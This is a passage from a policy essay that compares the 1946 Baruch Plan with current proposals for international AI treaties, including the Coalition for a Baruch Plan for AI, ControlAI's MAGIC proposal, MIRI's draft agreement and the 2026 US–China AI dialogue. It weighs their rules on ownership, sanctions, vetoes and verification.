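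In September the Coalition held an event in Washington. Guerreschi had planned it as the first of a series of roundtables, with a local co-host and a framing that might attract junior or senior officials from the State Department, the Commerce Department or the White House science office. He reports that it took place, but not who came. He then replaced the series with private consultations on what a US–China treaty should contain, basing the change "on what we learned" without saying what that was. Private talks may suit officials who cannot be seen discussing such a treaty, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials are taking part.

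By the autumn of 2026 he claimed "working channels" to four of twelve "power brokers", up from two of ten a year earlier, if the two phrases mean similar things. He did not report his progress against his targets for the year, and he named nobody who had agreed to take the treaty to Trump.

### What the Trump–Xi meetings produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and each time AI was on the agenda in some form.

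AI was a minor item at the Beijing summit of 13–15 May. The White House's summary of the leaders' main meeting, which Sinocism reproduces, covers trade, fentanyl, oil and Iran, but does not mention AI. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between the two governments.

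Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept export controls on chips out of it. Within a week, after a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a first dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

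The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The dialogue is about AI in general, and its announced aims do not include preventing superintelligence in the Coalition's sense.

Bessent described those aims in a speech on 10 November. The two sides would compare methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command and warn each other directly of serious incidents. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

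The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, added little. Xi appealed for co-ordination, and Trump spoke against global rules. Xinhua reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but no new agreement on AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two men holding hands and hugging briefly, while the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

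In total, the year produced an alert channel and an agreement to talk. Both are worth having, and the two governments had held no dialogue on AI since Trump returned to office in January 2025. Neither limits what the two countries may build. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise against anything like arms control. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation, confined to dangers both sides share, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. Guerreschi could rightly reply that exchanging good practices will not stop a race, but their proposal is much closer to what the two governments have agreed to do.

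No public evidence connects these results to the Coalition. The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before the Coalition existed, and the 2026 dialogue continues those talks. Bessent proposed the alert channel for the United States, and Guerreschi claims no part in it in his autumn appeal. If Trump came to support a treaty, it would be hard to say who had persuaded him, because columnists and a think tank much closer to him are also urging him to make a deal with China on AI, usually a smaller one. His next meeting with Xi was due at the G20 summit, at Trump's golf club in Florida.

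## Essays that draw lessons for AI from the plan's failure

Few commentators on AI outside the Coalition mention the Baruch Plan by name, but at least three essays do so and draw a lesson from its failure. The campaign group ControlAI published one in August 2024, the editor of a Los Alamos magazine wrote another in January 2026, and a blogger published the third on 14 June 2026 to mark the plan's eightieth anniversary. None appeared in a newspaper or a policy journal. A commentary for the *Financial Times* and an article in *Foreign Affairs* brought the same history to more readers, but the commentary opens without naming Baruch, and the article mentions him only as an envoy.

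Academic work has also helped spread the comparison. A *Financial Times* op-ed on international control discussed Zaidi and Dafoe's study. The popular economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the study's abstract in a 2023 post, *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, a month before Clark's remark to *The Economist*.

Anyone who wants to revive the plan has to treat its failure as avoidable with better tactics, as Guerreschi does when he blames the veto. Other writers take the failure as a warning about how great powers behave, and look for something those powers might accept. Of these, ControlAI comes closest to calling for a revival, writing that "we might revisit the proposal for an international organisation", but the anniversary blogger suspects that a monopoly over a dangerous technology "may be far less feasible" than an agency with limited powers.

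### ControlAI's two precedents

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to keep people in control of advanced AI, published *Cold War to Code War* on 15 August 2024, about six weeks after Guerreschi announced his Coalition. The paper presents the Baruch Plan as the "alternative" to decades of nuclear danger, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet leaders feared was cover for an attack, and a Norwegian research rocket that Russian leaders briefly mistook for an attack in 1995. ControlAI argues that safety under deterrence rests only on the belief that people will act rationally enough.

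ControlAI's summary of the plan is fuller than most, covering American disarmament, a ban on nuclear weapons, international control, and removing the veto so that the United Nations could punish violations quickly. But it omits that the United States would have disarmed last. Without that detail, the Soviet Union seems to have refused only because it was reluctant to give up sovereignty, which is the lesson ControlAI draws.

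The other precedent is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s to cap their missile launchers. Each side checked the other's compliance remotely, mainly by satellite, so neither needed inspectors on the other's territory. ControlAI accepts that SALT did little to reduce existing arsenals, but credits it with building enough trust for deeper cuts later.

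ControlAI proposes to pursue the Baruch Plan's goal using SALT's method. Countries would first agree on what makes AI dangerous, then build trust through shared technical standards, shared code repositories or outside audits of AI systems. They would wait until after that to set up an ambitious organisation to stop dangerous AI from spreading. The organisation would also fund safe uses of AI, so that every member had a stake in how fast the technology advanced. ControlAI doesn't say whether the organisation would own anything, what penalties it could impose or how its members would vote. It also doesn't propose a limit for the early measures to verify, whereas SALT was built around a limit on launchers.

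The early measures resemble SALT less than ControlAI suggests. Satellites can count missile silos without the other country's cooperation, but an auditor needs access to the company and its systems, and that access is closer to the inspection that Moscow resisted. A shared code repository could also spread the capabilities that the later organisation is meant to contain.

The essay's weakest claim is that giving up this kind of power is "largely symbolic". The Soviet Union would have had to let a foreign authority run plants on its soil and abandon a bomb it was already building. A government that expects its security to depend on AI would be giving up something just as real.

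The argument for verifying from a distance is much better. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the Los Alamos essay, describes how Stalin and his successors resisted Western inspectors for decades. The deadlock eased as satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling made it possible to watch nuclear activity remotely. If these tools had existed in 1946, one of the Soviet objections would have mattered less.

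The timing of SALT is a bigger problem for ControlAI's argument. ControlAI treats SALT as a first step towards something like the Baruch Plan, but the first agreements came in 1972, twenty-six years after Baruch's speech. By then the superpowers had run the arms race that the plan was meant to prevent, and each could already destroy the other. ControlAI fears that AI could cause human extinction, so it can hardly recommend waiting until a similar point in AI development.

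ControlAI has since called more directly for an international prohibition, with a "trust but verify" regime, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). Andrea Miotti, the group's founder and chief executive, does not mention the Baruch Plan or propose an international organisation, but he does offer a better counterpart to the satellites used to verify SALT. The data centres that train powerful AI use as much electricity as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists has mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from freely available images. Such images can show where a data centre is and how fast it is growing, but not what its chips are computing.

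Miotti's treaty also has penalties of a kind. If anyone outside the group tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence co-operation. Each government would act for itself, so there would be no veto to waive. But Miotti does not say what would happen to a member that cheated, the case that worried Baruch most.

ControlAI's reading of nuclear history has shifted too. In 2024 it used the near misses to argue that the world had been lucky, which suggests that the world needed the Baruch Plan. Miotti answers doubts about a treaty by noting that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. This suggests that the world has survived with much less than the plan.

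### The anniversary essay and the case for a partial agency

In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, on the blog Signore Galilei, the blogger first asks readers to imagine that leading scientists warn of an existential threat, the president agrees with them, and the United States offers international control, but its main rival blocks the plan. The scenario sounds like a story about pausing AI, but the blogger then reveals that it happened in 1946.

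The blogger presents the Soviet side fairly and calls the American offer to disarm later "a pinky promise". The phrase is harsh, but Baruch set no date for disarming and no test for when it should happen.

The blogger is unsure which lessons matter most, but offers three. One is that international agreements are hard, especially with dictatorships, and can fail even when "the very best people" negotiate in the best faith. The 1946 talks are a poor example of that, because the negotiators distrusted each other, with some reason. A promise with no date attached is not obviously good faith, and Zaidi and Dafoe found that support for radical control schemes in these years could be "tenuous and cynical".

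The blogger also concludes that a few small changes to history could have spared the world much existential risk, and adds, "Thank Petrov they weren't necessary." Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the point about dictatorships, because if agreement was so difficult, small changes probably would not have produced it. The blogger doesn't say which changes would have been enough, and Stalin's bomb programme, which began before the talks, was a large obstacle.

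The most useful of the three lessons concerns monopoly. The blogger suggests that a "partial, targeted enforcement agency" may be much more feasible than a single powerful body that holds the whole technology. The evidence is the IAEA, which the blogger describes as much weaker than Baruch's Authority. Governments did create the IAEA, in 1957, and it still exists.

But the IAEA was feasible largely because it did not restrict the great powers' weapons. Summerscales traces it to President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, which offered countries nuclear know-how if they promised not to build weapons. France, India and Pakistan went on to develop bombs after receiving peaceful help, and the arms race continued until the world had produced well over 50,000 nuclear weapons. Whether a similar agency would be good enough for AI depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. It might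 help against terrorists who want help with biological weapons, since the leading countries share that fear. It would not address the danger of a leading country building a superintelligence nobody can control, because it would exempt the leading countries.

The blogger says that some people want to keep racing on AI, some want to pause and others want partial measures, but does not endorse a policy. The lesson about monopoly, however, supports partial measures.

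One reader replied with a more recent example. In December 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the Budapest Memorandum, in exchange for a Russian promise not to attack it and security assurances from the United States and other states. Russia invaded anyway, and the reader thinks the world has learned from this that only nuclear weapons make a country safe, so each state has a reason to want them even though this puts everyone in more danger. The reader proposes building trust through costly signals, meaning concessions that a government would not make unless it intended to keep its word. The reader concedes that Ukraine could not simply have used the weapons it held.

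Ukraine's experience is a better argument for Baruch's sanctions than anything in the essay. Ukraine disarmed first and relied on promises, and Russia, as a permanent member of the Security Council, could veto any punishment there. Baruch wanted to settle the penalties and remove the veto over them before anyone disarmed. The example also shows how much he was asking, since states able to enforce such penalties against a nuclear power may still decide that the risk of war is too great.

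### The Los Alamos essay on secrecy and scarce materials

An essay by Owen Summerscales, editor of the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine *Actinide Research Quarterly*, is dated 5 January 2026. It is mostly a history of the Baruch Plan and its successors, but it ends with a short section on whether its lessons apply to AI. In that section, the laboratory's historian, Nic Lewis, asks, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" Lewis means that people know the technology is a threat but don't yet know what will follow from it.

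If AI has reached the same point as nuclear weapons in September 1945, the race has already started, because Stalin had ordered his crash programme the month before. The comparison implies that there is still time to act, but less securely than it seems to, since it relies only on Baruch's speech being nine months away.

Lewis concludes that preventing a runaway arms race requires "a good faith, large-scale, international coalition". That is probably right, but Lewis's account shows how little good faith there was at the time. Lewis says that Truman "wasn't really on board" with giving up the American stockpile and sharing secrets with Moscow, and that people generally expected the Soviets to refuse inspectors and sanctions they could not veto. Lewis doesn't explain how today's governments would do better, or propose a treaty or agency for AI.

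The history in the essay is more useful than its stated lesson. American officials had kept even the discovery of plutonium secret. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, objected that nobody can hide a fact of nature for long, and that trying to would only encourage the Soviets to build a bomb in secret. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report therefore focused on controlling uranium and predicted that atomic secrets would disappear once its scheme was fully working. According to Summerscales, every later non-proliferation scheme has also restricted materials more than knowledge.

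The advanced chip is AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, and Bengio and Miotti both base their hopes for verification on it. Summerscales writes that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more common than the consultants of 1946 believed, and a monopoly over the mines was no longer workable. Had the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan, the Authority might have lost its main means of control within about ten years. Bengio and Miotti also fear that training could become cheap enough to escape monitoring. An agreement that relies on counting chips might therefore work only for a limited time.

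Summerscales also recounts Oppenheimer's later criticism of the American plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement." Oppenheimer thought Washington should have dealt directly with Soviet leaders at the highest level instead of relying on United Nations forums with little diplomatic power. This advice fits a summit between presidents better than a constituent assembly in Geneva, although Oppenheimer is usually cited in support of a world authority.

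### Smaller requests in more prominent places

The Financial Times commentary *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* praises the American offer of 1946 as "unprecedented and noble" and urges governments to be as wise now as they were then. But it proposes much less than the offer did. It wants governments to try to control the most harmful military aspects of AI and make sure that everyone shares in the gains, starting with rules for AI in nuclear weapons. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation hosts the opening of the commentary.

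Such rules would cover one use of AI, without requiring a world body to own laboratories or stopping companies from building more capable systems. The commentary concedes that critics who say China and Russia will never agree are probably right "in the short run", but draws the lesson from the nuclear age that stability can take decades. On this reading, the failure of 1946 was a long delay. That is encouraging for a modest rule that governments can keep proposing, but would be little comfort to the Coalition, which believes very little time is left.

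The praise is also rather generous, because the commentary's opening leaves out the conditions that came with the offer.

Kissinger and Allison (2023) give the warning most bluntly in *The Path to AI Arms Control*. Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State who had negotiated with Moscow over SALT, and the political scientist Graham Allison retell the failure of 1946 without mentioning Baruch's sanctions or veto waiver. They then compare the failed proposals of the nuclear era with current ones, including Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's wish to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's proposal for a global governing body. They argue that all three would make leading states "subordinate their own sovereignty".

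The comparison is strongest as an argument against Marcus's global body, which would take over decisions that states now make for themselves. It applies less well to the pause, because a government that halts its own companies for six months, or agrees with a rival that both will do so, keeps its authority and can start again. Kissinger and Allison make a broader historical claim that does apply to the pause. They say no great power has ever given up a technology it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France, which had American protection, built their own bombs.

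That record should worry anyone who wants to revive the plan, but it doesn't show that limits are impossible. The same article lists a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, limits on missile defences and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers accepted because they faced common dangers. Because these agreements left both superpowers with nuclear weapons, they support restraint between rivals much better than they support international ownership.

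Kissinger and Allison therefore asked for steps that the two governments could take quickly. They wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to talk privately about AI around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November, and to appoint a group of American and Chinese scientists to advise them. In the longer run they favoured an agency like the IAEA. The two governments held talks the following May, but no such agency exists yet.

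## Ownership, sanctions and the veto: what the advocates keep from 1946

The table below compares each advocate's position with Baruch's. "Adopted" means the advocate takes the same position, "changed" means they keep part of it in another form, and "rejected" means they take the opposite one. Baruch left the veto over adoption in place, so "rejected" in that column marks a plan that would remove it. His speech did not deal with the veto over decisions, so that column uses the American position of July 1946, which left administrative decisions to the Authority. The last two rows cover *Taking control* (2023) and MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), which ask for as much as Baruch did without relying on his name.

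| Advocate or text | International ownership | Sanctions | Veto over punishment | Veto over decisions | Veto over adoption | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, 2018 | Changed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Clark, 2023 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Bengio, 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
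| Guerreschi and the Coalition, 2024–25 | Changed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Changed | Rejected | Changed |
| ControlAI, 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Changed |
| Lewis (Los Alamos), 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anniversary blogger, 2026 | Rejected | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
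| Guerreschi and the Coalition, 2026 appeals | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Adopted | Not mentioned |
| *Taking control*, 2023 | Adopted | Changed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Changed | Rejected |
| MIRI's draft, 2025 | Rejected | Changed | Rejected | Rejected | Changed | Changed |

The table omits Tallinn because the only record of his remark is Guerreschi's statement that Tallinn "suggested" the plan. It also omits Bostrom, who described the plan without recommending it.

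Of the 48 cells in the first eight rows, 40 are marked "not mentioned" and only one is marked "adopted". This is partly because several of the calls are very short. Clark, Hogarth and Bengio each wrote about one sentence on the plan, and someone who brings up the 1946 plan to show how large an effort AI needs has no reason to discuss penalties.

Ownership was central to the 1946 plan and is widely praised, but none of the eight adopts it in full. Hogarth wanted laboratories to lead his world organisation, Guerreschi's Lab would work alongside private companies that kept their own models, and the anniversary blogger doubts that a monopoly is feasible. Guerreschi came closest in June 2023, when he wanted member states to hand over all their advanced AI, but he backed away from that within a year.

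None of the advocates in the first eight rows specifies sanctions. Guerreschi proposed embargoes and military strikes in 2023 but had dropped them by 2024. In his first appeal on Manifund, he wanted a safety agency to "set and enforce" global standards but didn't name a consequence for breaking them. This vagueness was useful when the campaign was recruiting small countries, and it is just as useful now that the campaign is flattering two presidents.

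The Coalition moved the veto question, for a time, from punishing violators to adopting the treaty. A constituent assembly that decides by majority is a sensible answer if, as Guerreschi believes, the veto killed the plan in 1946, but it does not address Baruch's worry about violations by states that had already signed. Even if the assembly succeeded, the charter would provide no penalty for a great power that later broke it, and that power could veto any penalty in the Security Council.

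The 2026 campaign depends on both Trump and Xi, so the Coalition is in the same position on adoption as Baruch was. Its public appeals do not mention the veto he wanted to remove, although its Strategic Memo has a chapter on enforcement.

The advocates' silence about the order of steps is more surprising, because that order divided Washington and Moscow at least as deeply as the veto did. ControlAI wants to build trust before creating an organisation, and Guerreschi's assembly would admit the leading powers last. Neither ControlAI nor Guerreschi explains how much inspection must be in place before a leading company has to stop.

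### One facility for all frontier research

In *Taking control*, written for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Akash Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most mental work. MAGIC would be the world's only AGI project, with scientists from every signatory country working in closed facilities on an isolated network.

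Miotti and Wasil would let only the MAGIC consortium train models with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs during training. They describe this limit as around the size of ChatGPT. To train a model below that limit but above a lower "danger threshold", a company would first have to convince a regulator that its work was safe. MAGIC would not restrict smaller models.

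This is international ownership in the sense of 1946. It closely resembles Baruch's arrangement for atomic explosives, under which only the Authority could do the research and it would license others to do safer work. The main difference is that Baruch also wanted the Authority to have dominion over uranium and thorium, while Miotti and Wasil leave AI chips with their owners and rely on governments to monitor the few data centres large enough to matter.

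They say much less about who would decide. MAGIC could develop powerful systems once its researchers and "world leaders" had compelling evidence that it could do so safely, but they give no voting rule and do not say how many leaders must agree. MAGIC would also set and revise the limits, which signatories would discuss at least once a year. These would be contentious votes. A cap that is too high lets somebody build AGI outside the consortium, and one that is too low holds up harmless work. (The paper has these two errors the wrong way round in one passage.)

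Under the proposal in Miotti and Wasil's paper, states that stay out would lose access to advanced chips and might face economic sanctions until they joined. Diplomats would also try to stop them from building smarter-than-human systems. Members would have to demonstrate compliance, but the paper specifies no penalty for a member that cheats.

Their substitute is an emergency "kill switch", a system for detecting danger, raising the alarm and halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Regulators would run drills, such as having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. These would help against an accident or a careless company but do little against a government behind the violation, because the switch depends on developers and data-centre owners obeying regulators.

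The paper also reverses Baruch's sequence. One major country, such as the United States or Britain, would cap its own companies first and then draft a treaty for the others, as Gromyko wanted. That country would risk less than the United States would have in 1946, because it would keep its existing models and could lift the cap. Miotti and Wasil expected most of the major AI powers to sign within twelve months of the summit, but none did.

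### MIRI's draft agreement

Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, no international body would run a laboratory or own chips. Countries and companies would keep their hardware, but within 120 days of the agreement taking effect they would have to move every large cluster into a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Only parties to the agreement could own such clusters.

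The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in *Taking control*. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. The limit on unmonitored clusters would reinforce the limit on training. The largest cluster that anyone could keep unmonitored would have 16 H100s, which according to MIRI take about a week to perform 10²² operations. A run at the upper limit is a hundred times larger, so it would take that cluster nearly two years.

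That margin shrinks as methods improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ now, about twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that makes training more efficient. It admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and the ban is the most intrusive part of the draft, but without it the limit on computation would soon do little to limit capability.

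An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and might add other members. MIRI's *Summary* describes it as acting by "unanimous consensus", so each member could block any decision. Each could also veto the actions of the agreement's technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both members approved it.

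MIRI's draft lets the Council choose the penalty when it finds a violation. The Council can demand more monitoring, require the offender to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The consensus rule has no exception for a member accused of a violation, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself, a power that Baruch wanted to remove.

MIRI gets around this veto by letting states act alone. Any party may take necessary and proportionate measures if there is credible evidence that anyone, party or not, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules. It should normally try trade restrictions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy the data centre by military force. The other parties promise in advance not to treat this as aggression.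 The Council reviews the action afterwards, also by consensus, so China, for example, could block a ruling against its own strike.

These measures would also apply to states that stay out of the agreement, because MIRI argues that a halt limited to the leaders in AI would not last. It estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps two years into a joint American and Chinese pause. The reasoning is sound if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes. But it changes the veto over adoption in a way Baruch never proposed, since a government could refuse to sign and still be bound by the central rule.

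*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes closer to Baruch on punishment. The draft, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would create a council of fifteen members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, and the other ten members would serve two-year terms. A simple majority could order an inspection or find a violation, and no state could veto either decision.

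That version also makes leaving difficult. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or disable them. It would still be subject to Protective Actions afterwards. The only remaining veto is over changes to the main text, which every party would have to accept, so any party could block an amendment that would weaken the treaty.

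MIRI says the smaller council in the November draft reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", and adds that an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer parties have to consent. MIRI is probably right about what the United States and China would sign. But the Council cannot condemn either of them, and they are the two countries most able to build a superintelligence.

### A violation, step by step

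Suppose the United States has accepted a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and one of its laboratories, with the government's approval, is secretly training a model with ten times that much. About 3,900 H100s running at half their rated speed could finish the run in two months.

If Baruch's terms were applied to AI, a violation would be fairly simple to identify once somebody found the data centre. The Authority would run every data centre of that size, so any that it did not run would be a violation, whatever the computers were doing. In the speech reproduced by Atomic Archive, Baruch calls operation by anyone other than the Authority an "unambiguous danger signal". His list of five offences also includes running a dangerous project without a licence.

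Baruch does not say who would judge whether an offence had taken place, though he presumably meant the Security Council, with the American veto removed. The treaty would already set the penalty, at whatever severity the nations had chosen, but he does not explain in the speech how other countries would impose it on the strongest power in the world. The same training run might also have been legal during the early stages, before the leading power had to give anything up.

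Under Guerreschi's 2024 proposal, the United States could join the authority only together with China. If it has not joined, his texts from that year give the authority no means of acting against it. If it has, the safety agency might learn of the training run from intelligence services or from monitoring equipment that the security agency had certified. The building alone would not prove a violation, because American companies would still be training large models lawfully. The safety agency would have to show that this model fell outside the authority's current definition of safe AI.

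Member states could then vote. The extra votes Guerreschi offered the AI superpowers would apply in the organisation as well as in its founding assembly, so the United States would have a large say in its own case, though not necessarily enough to block the result. He names no penalty, so the process ends with the vote. The other members could withhold the Lab's products or chip-making equipment, but each would have to decide that for itself.

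The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI gives even less detail about the treaty it now wants Trump and Xi to lead. It says in its appeals that the treaty should reliably prevent superintelligence, but gives no procedure for detecting, ruling on or punishing a breach. In its first post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Coalition asked readers for "research support on treaty design". A campaign can reasonably leave the drafting to governments. But if the two leaders govern the treaty as equals, the United States will be able to block a ruling against itself, and the Coalition would need to say whether it accepts that.

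MIRI's draft is by far the most detailed on detection. A hidden cluster of 3,900 chips would be more than 240 times the size anyone may keep unmonitored. Its owner would have to obtain the chips without leaving a gap in chip sales records, draw the electricity without anyone noticing, and trust every engineer not to accept the asylum the agreement promises to whistleblowers.

Suppose one of them talks and China raises the matter. The United States must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is poor, China can request a challenge inspection, and the United States would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States can block it by voting no. It can block a formal finding of violation in the same way, and with it any order to give up the chips.

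The collective procedure ends there, and China may then act alone. It could impose trade restrictions and, if the run continued, attack the data centre. The United States would have promised not to retaliate, but Chinese leaders would be foolish to rely on that promise when the United States had just broken its promise not to train the model. The draft therefore covers every step, but in the hardest case, where there is no collective verdict, it relies on a possible attack by one nuclear power on another. MIRI hopes the threat would keep anyone from starting the run, and says this deterrence is "core to the effectiveness" of the agreement.

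With the fifteen-member council, eight votes would be enough to send in the inspectors or call for sanctions, even if the United States objected. The United States might still refuse to let the inspectors in. But China would then be responding to a public ruling backed by other countries, which is safer than acting on its own intelligence.

### Can ownership work without penalties?

The consultants of 1946 thought a plan could work without a list of punishments, and their case is stronger than Baruch's impatience with it suggests. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that a nation might join intending to cheat. It relied on a strategic balance of plants among nations, so that a seizure would be "a clear signal of warlike intent" to others still able to respond. During the transition most of the facilities would still be in the United States, so a breakdown would leave the Americans ahead.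 The report's tests for a good plan include manageable enforcement and warning early enough to act on, and a plan can pass both without listing punishments.

Their approach also avoids promising enforcement that nobody can deliver. In the worked example, the other countries could vote to punish the United States under Baruch's rules, but they would then face the same choice as if the rules did not exist, because no treaty can make them strong enough to win. International ownership, by contrast, makes cheating harder, because a state that has never run its own enrichment plant or large data centre has more to build and learn.

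Baruch argued that a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Each government would prefer that another took the risk of acting, and the longer they had to argue, the more likely they were to do nothing. He told the Commission that people wanted "an international law with teeth in it". If penalties were agreed in advance, governments would still be tempted to wait, but waiting would itself breach the treaty. Such penalties would probably matter most in cases well short of war, such as a member obstructing inspectors or a small state running an unlicensed project, where force would be disproportionate and the problem would be easy to ignore.

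The consultants' argument depends on three conditions that AI may not meet. The most obvious is time. They expected a year's warning after the seizure of an atomic plant, but a data centre is ready to use on the day it is seized. With 100,000 H100s, the run in the example would take less than three days. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need, and it could be far more than that, but the warning would be measured in days or months and might come after the damage. MIRI concedes that letting chips exist leaves little time to stop a state that breaks out. If the world dismantled its chips and the factories that make them, it says, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

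A finished AI model would also be harder to protect than the Authority's plutonium, because it is a set of files that can be copied. A government that wanted the plutonium would have had to send soldiers to take it, and everyone would have seen them. An international laboratory that built a dangerous model would have to guard against its own staff and against a theft that its owners might never notice. MAGIC's isolated network and security clearances are meant to prevent this, but they would have to work indefinitely.

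The most serious difficulty concerns the strategic balance. If one state seized the atomic plants on its soil, the others could use theirs to build bombs and deter it. With AI, the equivalent would be for the other states to start training superintelligences of their own. That might help if the fear is that one country will dominate the rest, but not if the fear is that nobody can control the system, because every extra project adds to the danger. A single facility also raises the older problem of seizure, since the host country could take it and no other state would have one like it. Miotti and Wasil do not say where MAGIC would be.

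Ownership without fixed penalties would still end the race between companies, whose own governments can punish them under ordinary law. It would also restrain most states, which cannot make advanced chips and would lose access to them. Against the United States or China it would provide little more than a warning, though written penalties would not add much. The stronger argument for Baruch's additions is that they would let other countries impose a serious sanction, such as a joint cut-off of chip-making equipment, before anyone considered bombing a data centre. For that purpose the veto waiver matters more than the exact penalty, because MIRI's November draft has a full list of penalties and still leaves China to act alone.

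All of this assumes that the international body owns nearly everything dangerous. Lilienthal's consultants could leave out penalties only because the Authority's monopoly would have made any mine or plant outside it a warning sign. The Lab that Guerreschi proposed in 2024 would operate alongside private companies, so a large training run outside it would be normal business. His proposal drops both that monopoly and the penalties that Baruch had added.

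## Objections to the analogy and the response of governments

The main scholarly study of the Baruch Plan's lessons for AI appeared in March 2021, two years before Clark mentioned the plan to *The Economist*. Zaidi and Dafoe drew nine lessons from the attempts to control atomic energy between 1944 and 1951. Most are warnings, but the first is encouraging for the Coalition: proposals that normally look naive or extreme can become official policy if a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in crisis.

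### Fickle supporters, secrecy and scientists

Some of the most powerful supporters of international control in 1946 were officials who put national power first, whom Zaidi and Dafoe call realists. They were a minority, but they had the influence to turn a proposal into policy, and they easily gave up on international control. Some thought talks would be popular and the Soviet Union would take the blame if they failed. Others believed Baruch's terms were the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. Idealists also changed their minds, and by mid-1947 Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

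The Coalition is now seeking the same kind of support. It hopes Trump will back a treaty for the sake of his popularity and legacy, but a president with those motives could drop the treaty once it stopped serving them. Zaidi and Dafoe would still want his support. They advise campaigners to bring together people with different motives and prepare for some to leave.

Secrecy distorted American policy as well. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was nearly right. But secrecy rules stifled the people who disagreed with Groves, and he persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last, which gave Truman less reason to bargain. Even the military planners were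 badly informed. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

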